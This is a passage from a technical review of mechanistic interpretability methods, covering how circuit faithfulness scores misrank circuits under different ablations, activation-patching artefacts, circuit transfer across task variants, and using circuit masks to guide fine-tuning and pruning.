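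We suspect that KL divergence is partly responsible, because it has no upper limit. A circuit that guesses evenly among 64 options loses only about 4 points, but one that is confidently wrong can lose any amount. When a known InterpBench circuit was misranked under zero ablation, the gap in scores exceeded 48 points in a quarter of cases, which requires the known circuit to give the model's answers almost no probability. Zero ablation seems to make some good circuits confidently wrong, while damaged circuits make less confident errors and lose fewer points. The formula isn't the whole explanation, because scores based on logit or probability differences still misranked 19 and 25 percent of pairs under zero ablation over all fourteen tasks, compared with 33 percent for KL divergence.

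### Circuits from automated searches

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and cut every result to the size of the published or known circuit. The methods were ACDC, two attribution methods (EAP and EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over connections. These are the misranking rates for pairs found by the same method on the four tasks with ordinary models, again with the average loss in points:

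| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With values from other prompts, the rates are 13.2 to 24.4 percent. These are higher than the rates for the edited circuits, probably because repeated searches return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. The median loss was two thirds of a point, and only 36 of the 5,316 pairs lost five points or more.

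These percentages also slightly understate how often the score misranks a pair. About 15 percent of the pairs tie on answer agreement and can't be misranked, but Geng and colleagues keep them in the denominator. Without them, the worse circuit had the higher score in 21 percent of pairs with values from other prompts and in 49 percent with zeros, which is about what choosing at random would give.

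The learned masks have the lowest misranking rate in the table when the replacements come from other prompts. On the InterpBench tasks, their rate is the highest of the four methods, at 16.2 percent, but the average loss is only 0.12 points. So neither rate is much evidence of whether learning a mask makes a circuit easier or harder to judge.

The acronym task is more informative about component masks because each mask selects eight whole attention heads. The published circuit has 88 percent answer agreement, circuits from the other three methods average 83 to 86 percent, and the learned masks average 33 percent. All 30 runs gave different masks, whereas the other methods each returned only four to six distinct circuits. With values from other prompts, the score misranked just 6 percent of the pairs of learned masks, presumably because their quality varied so much that most comparisons were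 easy. With zeros, it misranked 52 percent, and in one pair the mask with the higher score had answer agreement 66 points lower.

This is a poor result for mask learning, but the test may not have been fair. Training stopped after 300 updates, and the researchers kept only the highest-ranked heads to get each mask to the required size, so the final mask may differ from the one training would have reached.

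### Is the yardstick any better?

Geng and colleagues call the circuit with higher answer agreement the better one, but the faithfulness score is sometimes the better guide. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 percent and "John" 49 percent. One circuit reverses the two numbers, and another gives "Mary" 99 percent. The first circuit has the wrong top answer but a KL divergence of 0.0008, while the second has the right top answer and a divergence of 1.57. Most people would call the first the more faithful copy, yet it fails on answer agreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can legitimately disagree near such a tie. They reply that scores based on logit and probability differences fail as well, and that in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, all three scores are higher for the circuit with lower answer agreement. However, only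 144 of those cases involve a loss of five points or more, and both alternative scores reward a larger lead for the right answer even when it exceeds the full model's.

Some of the small reversals must also be noise. Suppose circuit A matches the model but B doesn't on 3 percent of prompts, and B matches it but A doesn't on 2 percent. On 100 new prompts, B would match the model more often than A about a quarter of the time. The score and the measure used to check it come from different sets of 100 prompts, so there would be reversals even if circuits were ranked by answer agreement on the validation prompts. The rate of those reversals would be the right baseline for the rates above.

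The test used to decide which circuit is worse is itself a keep-only test, with its own distorted context. A circuit that does well with zeros and badly with values from other prompts counts as misranked, although the fault could equally lie with the values from other prompts. As the previous section explained, changing the replacement changes what a circuit has to supply. The test can also be a weak standard. On the documentation task, the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34 percent of answers, so a "better" circuit may still disagree with the model most of the time.

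### Restoring some of the context

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the automated searches. For each prompt, they recorded the signals in the full model's ordinary run. They then restored some of these signals in place of the replacements, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the score now favoured the circuit with higher answer agreement.

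They grouped the removed connections by receiving component and restored randomly chosen groups, making ten attempts with about 80 percent of the groups, then ten each with 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent. A case counted as repaired if a restoration that corrected the order on the validation prompts also corrected it on the test prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original replacements came from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, which typically meant one receiving component and 17 connections.

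The 100 cases are not a random sample. The researchers chose pairs that differed by at least half a point of answer agreement and were misranked on both sets of prompts, and they spread the cases across tasks, methods and types of replacement. Those two requirements exclude many accidental reversals, which is sensible for a test of causes, but we can't conclude from this sample that context distortion explains 96 percent of misrankings in general.

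The bigger problem is that one success in as many as 50 attempts counts as a repair. If each restoration had an even chance of changing the order, ten attempts would almost always include one that did, and the change might well persist on new prompts because the restored connections are the same. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how many it could make wrong. If that number were also near 96, the experiment would show only that rankings are sensitive to context, not that the normal context favours the better circuit.

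That sensitivity still matters, and so does the failure of scores based on zeros, where the losses are far too large to be explained by noise or near-ties. With values from other prompts, a large difference in score is usually a reasonable guide, but a small one isn't enough to choose between circuits. Reporting answer agreement next to the score requires no extra runs, since both come from the same ones. Neither number identifies a mechanism, as Geng and colleagues say of answer agreement.

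### Two prompts in one run

Patching a few components into an intact run disturbs much less. The 2023 variable-binding mask replaces ten components at one token, and the rest compute as usual. The ten activations come from one source run, so they are consistent with each other, though not always with the rest of the patched run. After the patch, nine heads may carry x = 52 while other components still carry traces of x = 31, a combination that no single prompt would produce.

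Such mixtures can matter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads in GPT-2 small with their values from prompts that name three different people. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the right name's lead by 3.68 logits. Replacing only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by more, at least 4.7 logits. Either some of the other 118 heads normally reduce the right name's lead, or the mixture disrupts them.

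Patching components one at a time may not reveal an interaction of this kind. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers, and used the connection between the two layers to estimate what an undetected interaction would look like. In 171 runs, the estimated interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both layers together as when they patched one at a time. A learned mask is trained on joint patches, so its score includes such interactions, whether or not they occur in normal runs.

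*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a geometric version of the problem. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first number of the first pair into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that in this setting, patching single coordinates enough times is certain to produce unnatural activations. Patching whole components keeps each component's output natural, but the residual stream is a sum of many outputs, and replacing some of them can still produce a total that never occurs naturally.

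### The dispute over patched subspaces

The best-known argument about unnatural activations concerns patching single directions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used gradient descent to find a direction that carries the order of the two names in the Mary and John task. They searched both inside the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after that layer.

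The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its internal directions cannot affect the output. A learned direction can combine one of these with a dormant direction, one that could change the answer but barely varies between normal prompts. The patch then transfers the difference between the prompts along the ineffective part into the dormant part, as in the three-coordinate example in the first section.

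The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead. Above 100 percent, the wrong name leads on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The remaining part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, the learned direction has a large effect, although the whole vector has almost none. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of that effect. In the residual stream, the learned direction works nearly as well without that part, and Makelov and colleagues accept that it really carries the order of the names.

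*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. It attributes the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the first point in their original paper. In their toy network, rotating the coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one and turns the others into an ineffective and dormant pair. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

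For someone using component masks, the first row of the table matters more than the dispute. Patching all the MLP's internal numbers is equivalent to patching its output, which is what a component mask does, and that patch didn't move the answer towards the wrong name. Because such a patch doesn't activate dormant directions, the one complication is that an MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, in which case patching the whole vector would have no visible effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely for most MLPs.

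### How exposed whole components are

*Whose Effect Is It?* shows why patching part of an activation can appear to have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. The rest of the MLP in the table must therefore have an effect of about −55 percent. Training that rewards ever larger effects tends to find directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally offset. When the study changed only the training objective in fourteen models, from rewarding a larger effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared.

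We think a set of whole components can overshoot in the same way. Suppose patching head A moves the logit difference by 9 points towards the target, patching head C moves it 3 points back, and patching everything moves it by 6. The loss in the variable-binding study has no upper limit, so it favours a mask with A alone, even though C takes part in the normal computation. A simple check is to compare the mask's effect on the logit difference with the effect of patching every component. If the mask's effect is larger, the mask has left out something that moves the logit difference the other way.

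*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides the most direct evidence on abnormal routes. The researchers added hidden pathways to four models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers trained a patch direction on a task about "he" and "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the patch's successes depended mainly on those pathways. The researchers also patched the whole residual-stream vector at one token in the unmodified models. None of the successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range, in any of the eleven combinations of model and task.

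That is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the case most relevant to mixed prompts. When planted pathways kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination of values was unnatural, the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of the successes that depended on those pathways.

Prompt design can reduce the mixing. When the normal and altered prompts are more alike, a component's measured effect depends less on which of them supplies the rest of the run. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked heads by their effects when copied from the normal prompt into the altered one, then ranked them again for copying in the other direction. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.92 when they had the same two names swapped. With three different names,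 it fell to 0.51.

This is in tension with the advice to change x, y and the operation all at once. Changing all three in the source prompt helps distinguish between more rival explanations, but it also puts more conflicting information into one run. If a mask passes when only x changes and fails when everything changes, the conflicting information may have caused the failure, rather than a wrong hypothesis. Changing y and the operation one at a time would show where the failure begins.

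## Whether the located components hold up on new prompts and under editing

In the variable-binding study, the test problems had the same format as the training problems but different numbers and operation signs. Such a held-out set can't reveal whether a mask relies on some regularity of the format. If x always comes before y, for example, the test can't distinguish components that carry "the first number in the prompt" from components that carry the value of x.

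Swapping the order of the assignments shows whether the components carry the value of x or the first number in the prompt. Suppose the base prompt is "y = 2, x = 5, x + y =" (answer 7) and the source prompt is "y = 2, x = 8, x + y =" (answer 10). If the components carry x, patching them from the source into the base changes the answer to 10. The answer stays 7 if they carry the first number, because patching only replaces a 2 with a 2.

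Stronger tests change more about the prompt, or change the model itself. Here they are for a mask said to carry the value of x, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| What changes | Example | Narrower explanation that a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Values | three-digit numbers | the components handle only numbers like those in training |
| Wording | y assigned first, or a word problem | they carry the first number, not x |
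| Operation | multiplication | they belong to addition and subtraction |
| Task | "x = 31, y = 12, print x" | they belong to arithmetic |
| Success | prompts the model gets wrong | they play no part in the model's mistakes |
| The components | training only the selected ones | their activations matter, but they are no use for editing |

The 2023 mask passed the third of these tests when it transferred to multiplication. Failing a later test limits how general the claim can be but doesn't refute the original finding.

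Researchers usually filter out prompts that the unpatched model gets wrong, but a hypothesis about what a component carries should also explain some errors. Suppose the model answers 45 to "x = 31, y = 12, x + y =". If the selected heads fetched the wrong value of x, copying in their activations from a correctly answered prompt with the same x should fix the answer. If the mistake happened in the addition, the same patch should leave the answer at 45.

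### Filter heads on new lists and new questions

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran several of these tests on "filter heads", the heads in Llama-70B whose queries help it pick items out of a list. Their training prompts listed everyday objects in English on a single line, with the question after the list. The mask minimises:

loss = −logit of the target + average logit of the other items in the base list + λ × sum of the mask values

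With λ = 0.02, this selected 79 of the model's 5,120 heads. A test counts as a success if the target gets the highest score of all the items in the base list. The researchers used 512 examples that the model answers correctly without a patch. They averaged each query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different places, which removed information about position and raised scores by 7 to 10 points.

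The score compares only items in the base list, so it can't directly detect a patch that makes the model name the fruit from the source prompt. The heads might also carry a specific answer, such as "plum", and match it to the most similar item in the base list. To check, the researchers used source prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none. The patch still succeeded 80 percent of the time, so the heads seem to carry the criterion rather than an answer.

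The next table gives the success rates of the same 79 heads on other kinds of question.

| The question asks for | Success |
|---|---|
| an object of a given type (as in training) | 86% |
| a person with a given profession | 84% |
| a landmark in a given country | 58% |
| a person of a given nationality | 50% |
| a word that rhymes with another | 4% |

The unpatched model answers at least 98 percent of the first four kinds correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the lower scores for landmarks and nationalities. Adding an instruction before the list to recall the relevant facts raised those scores to 67 and 63 percent. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the heads work better when the model has already attached the relevant fact to each item. The heads fail almost completely on rhyming, which limits the claim to filtering by meaning.

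Success stayed close to 80 percent with seven wrong items in the list. The researchers also report strong transfer between languages and between single-line and bulleted lists. But they compared values of λ on pairs whose source prompt was in multiple-choice format, so transfer between formats is not an entirely independent test of the final mask.

In the most informative failure, patching the filter heads had almost no success when the question came before the list, even though the model is right 99.3 percent of the time in either order. The researchers suspected that, with the question first, the model marks each item as a match or not while reading it, instead of filtering at the end. To test this, they replaced the activations at each item with activations for the same word in a neutral text, which would remove any such mark. Accuracy fell to 46 percent with the question first but stayed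 at 96 percent with the question last. Testing more prompts in the original format would not have revealed this second method.

The filter heads are partly active when the question comes first. Copying their queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts succeeded 40 percent of the time.

### From filtering to counting

Sen Sharma and colleagues also trained a separate mask for each of six tasks that seem to need filtering. Heads found on one of the four selection tasks generally scored at least 70 percent on the other three, except for heads found on multiple choice. Heads found on the selection tasks failed on counting, but heads found on counting partly worked on selection. This would happen if counting used some of the same heads as selection, along with others that selection doesn't need.

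To test whether the model depends on these heads, they blocked each one from bringing information to the last token from anywhere except the start-of-text marker. They used only prompts that the intact model answers correctly.

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick it by letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
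| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The search returned 21 heads for the task in the last row, but patching them worked poorly even on the task's own prompts, and disabling them had almost no effect. Optimisation returns a mask whether or not the proposed mechanism exists.

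Testing on a new kind of question can reveal unnecessary parts of a mask, as it did for a finer mask over directions inside the heads. This mask scored 63 percent on objects and 42 percent on professions, which were absent from training. When the researchers left out everything from layer 52 upwards, the scores rose to 81 and 77 percent. The gain was nearly twice as large on professions.

Heads whose activity is most consistent across formats are not always the ones the model needs most. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as AAABAAA, written in words or symbols, and asked for the next element. They ranked heads by how consistently each one represents the pattern across languages, symbols and answer formats, and separately by an estimate of how much patching the head promotes the right answer. Removing the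 heads with the largest patching effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Removing the most format-independent heads lowered it by at most 20.7 points more than removing random heads, and reaching that peak required removing more heads. So a study needs to test both transfer and removal, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did.

### Circuits for variants of one task

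Transfer can fail even when the task seems to be exactly the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary and John task, tracking which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differ in wording, in the number of people or objects, or in labels ("Person X" for "Mary", for example). The researchers found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, using an attribution method and keeping the top 5 percent of connections. They then measured:

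shortfall = faithfulness of the new variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

Both circuits run on the same 200 test prompts. To decide how large a shortfall matters, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, allowing repeats, and scored the variant's own circuit on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the score differences as the variant's noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 points, and floors ranged from 1.3 points for one addition variant to 21.9 for one of the box variants. They counted a transfer as failed if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

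| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits were much less faithful on new prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant of the task may need all the components the other needs plus some more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

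The overall rate depends heavily on one task, because 101 of the 136 pairs are about boxes. The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Each variant's circuit came from one search on one set of 600 prompts, so some failures may reflect differences that would also appear between two searches on the *same* variant. Bayat Makou and colleagues had a baseline for such differences in their copying experiment, where circuits transferred well across word-frequency bands. Overlap doesn't fully explain the failures, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways.

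The circuit found for a task variant does not always score best on that variant. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models process gender, a circuit found on prompts about gender stereotypes scored higher on a pronoun task than the circuit found for that task. A good transfer score can therefore mean that the reference circuit was poor.

### When the denominator is almost zero

Rai and colleagues had to exclude a 137th pair. It used a variant that identifies two boxes by colour, and its noise floor in Qwen2.5-7B was about 122 points. The variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.57, while a circuit from another variant had 2.49. This happened because faithfulness is divided by the gap in logit difference between the full model and the empty circuit, which was close to zero on these prompts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the logit difference is 0.50 for the full model and 0.48 for the empty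 circuit. Raising a circuit's logit difference by 0.04, from 0.47 to 0.51, would then raise its faithfulness by 200 points, from −0.5 to 1.5.

The model was right on only 57 percent of these prompts, and choosing between the two objects at random would give 50 percent, so there was probably very little behavior for a circuit to reproduce. Reporting the two scores in the denominator next to every ratio would let readers recognise such cases.

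### Broader training prompts are not a cure

One obvious response is to train the mask on every variant at once. Rai and colleagues show why that can hide the problem. They mixed prompts from two different tasks in equal numbers and ran the search once. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
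| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but 15 percent of its connections appear only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit, and 28 percent in both. A researcher who saw only the scores of 0.92 and 0.70 might report one general mechanism when the search had combined two. The same thing happened in seven of nine task pairs with a cruder attribution method.

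A mask trained on a mixture of templates could do the same. It's safer to train on one template and test on the others, or to train separate masks and check whether each works on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues suggest that, before searching for circuits, prompts be grouped by which connections matter for them. Among the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping gave circuits with a clear division between the variants in four, while random grouping gave a division in two.

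### Editing as a test of location

For some time, there has been only weak evidence that the components found to do a task are the right place to change how the model does it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate where GPT models recall facts, and used the result to justify editing the weights of certain middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked fact by fact whether the layers with large patching effects were the best ones to edit, and found almost no relation. Which layer they edited mattered a great deal, but the patching results did not help them choose it.

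In the invented two-component model from the first section, an edit can succeed in a component that played no part in choosing between the cities. On the Colosseum prompt, head A supplies "Rome" and MLP B adds 2 points to every city. Rome has 7 points in total and Paris has 3. Suppose we train only B until it adds 8 points to "Paris" on this prompt instead of 2. Paris then has 9 points and the model answers "Paris". An edit can also fail in a component that the model does use, because the training was too weak or a backup kept supplying the old answer.

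### Using a mask to improve mathematics

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used a version of the 2023 method to choose which parts of a model to train. They took mathematics problems for which a model had produced one correct and one incorrect solution, and looked in one of the solutions for the token that changes the model's final answer from right to wrong, or the reverse. Their mask selects parts that favour the right continuation at that point. It covers single MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads, and it doubles a selected part's activation instead of copying one from another prompt. They trained only the selected parts, for up to 50 steps.

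The table gives accuracy before training and the gains in percentage points. LoRA is a standard method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Before | Selected parts only | Any part | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 80.7% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 41.1% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 74.2% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | 0.44% |
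| OLMo-2 7B | 73.9% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 | 0.25% |

Training helps a notable amount given how few parts it changes, but restricting it to the mask didn't make it more effective. Allowing changes anywhere did slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the other two, and three of the four differences are about a point or less.

The mask also didn't clearly protect other abilities. On tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, score changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.0 points both with and without the mask. One result favoured the mask when a simpler method was used to find the decisive token. In Gemma-2 9B, accuracy on trivia questions fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it. Under the same conditions in Gemma-2 2B, however, the mask reduced the gain in mathematics from 9.1 points to 2.9.

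Prakash and colleagues did not train a random selection of the same size or a rival mask, so we can't tell whether the mask found the right 0.17 percent or many other selections would have worked. Such controls are common when researchers measure faithfulness. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

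The test problems are also close to the training problems. The benchmark has 100 templates with 50 versions each, and the researchers split the versions rather than the templates between training and testing. The gains therefore show improvement on new versions of familiar problems, but are little evidence of improvement on new kinds of problem.

### Faithful circuits as places to intervene

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) did include random selections. It describes a software library, CircuitKIT, and reports some results from a wider audit of whether circuits are useful guides for changing a model.

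The audit's fine-tuning experiment compared training the 30 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's components that a circuit method ranked highest with training a random 30 percent or the whole model. The task was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training the components chosen by IBCircuit, which learns a mask, gave a score of 69.7 percent, compared with 66.7 for random components and 67.7 for the whole model. But across 16 combinations of method and model in the audit, circuits scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random selections.

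Training only part of the model limited the damage to its general language ability, but random selections did this about as well as circuits. The scores in work like that of Prakash and colleagues may therefore have stayed stable simply because small changes do little harm wherever they are made.

Location could still matter for much smaller selections. A random 30 percent of a model probably contains enough useful parts for any simple task, but a random 0.17 percent may not. BoolQ scores also have little room to differ, because a model can get about 62 percent by always answering "yes" without reading the passage.

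Seth and colleagues tested pruning by removing the 30 percent of components that each method ranked lowest. On BoolQ, pruning by IBCircuit's ranking preserved 98.6 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 57.1 percent for EAP-IG, an attribution method, and 51.9 percent for random removal. Across ten methods, those with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The faithfulness test replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with values from other prompts, whereas pruning removes those components. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness while lacking a component that both prompts need, such as MLP B in the invented model. This could explain a weak correlation, but not a strongly negative one.

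The −0.78 comes from one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues say that the sign changes between tasks. The value may also depend on how the pruned models fail. The unpruned model scored 75.5 percent. A model that always answers "no" scores about 38 percent, which preserves half of the unpruned score, while an equally broken model that always answers "yes" would preserve 82 percent of it.

Another experiment stored most of the model's weights at low precision and used each method to choose which components to protect. Faithfulness predicted the remaining accuracy when it was measured with zeros (a correlation of 0.73) but not when it was measured with values from other prompts (0.23). Both correlations are rough because they come from only nine methods.

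### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that changing certain components can produce a behavior, ideally without harming others. It does not by itself show that the unedited model normally uses those components for that behavior. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of methods for selecting neurons, makes a similar distinction. Pruning and safety editing require the selected neurons to be sufficient for the behavior and specific to it, while a claim to have found the mechanism also requires them to be necessary.

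Editing can still provide evidence about what components normally do if the hypothesis predicts which other problems the edit should affect. Suppose we train only the nine heads of the variable-binding mask, using addition problems on which the model retrieves the wrong x. If these heads retrieve x for every operation, multiplication and "print x" should improve too, but problems on which the model retrieves x correctly and adds wrongly should not. Training random heads from the same layers for the same number of steps should not produce this pattern. Even then, the heads might have learned to retrieve x during training, so the experiment would also need to disable them in the original model and check that retrieval fails.
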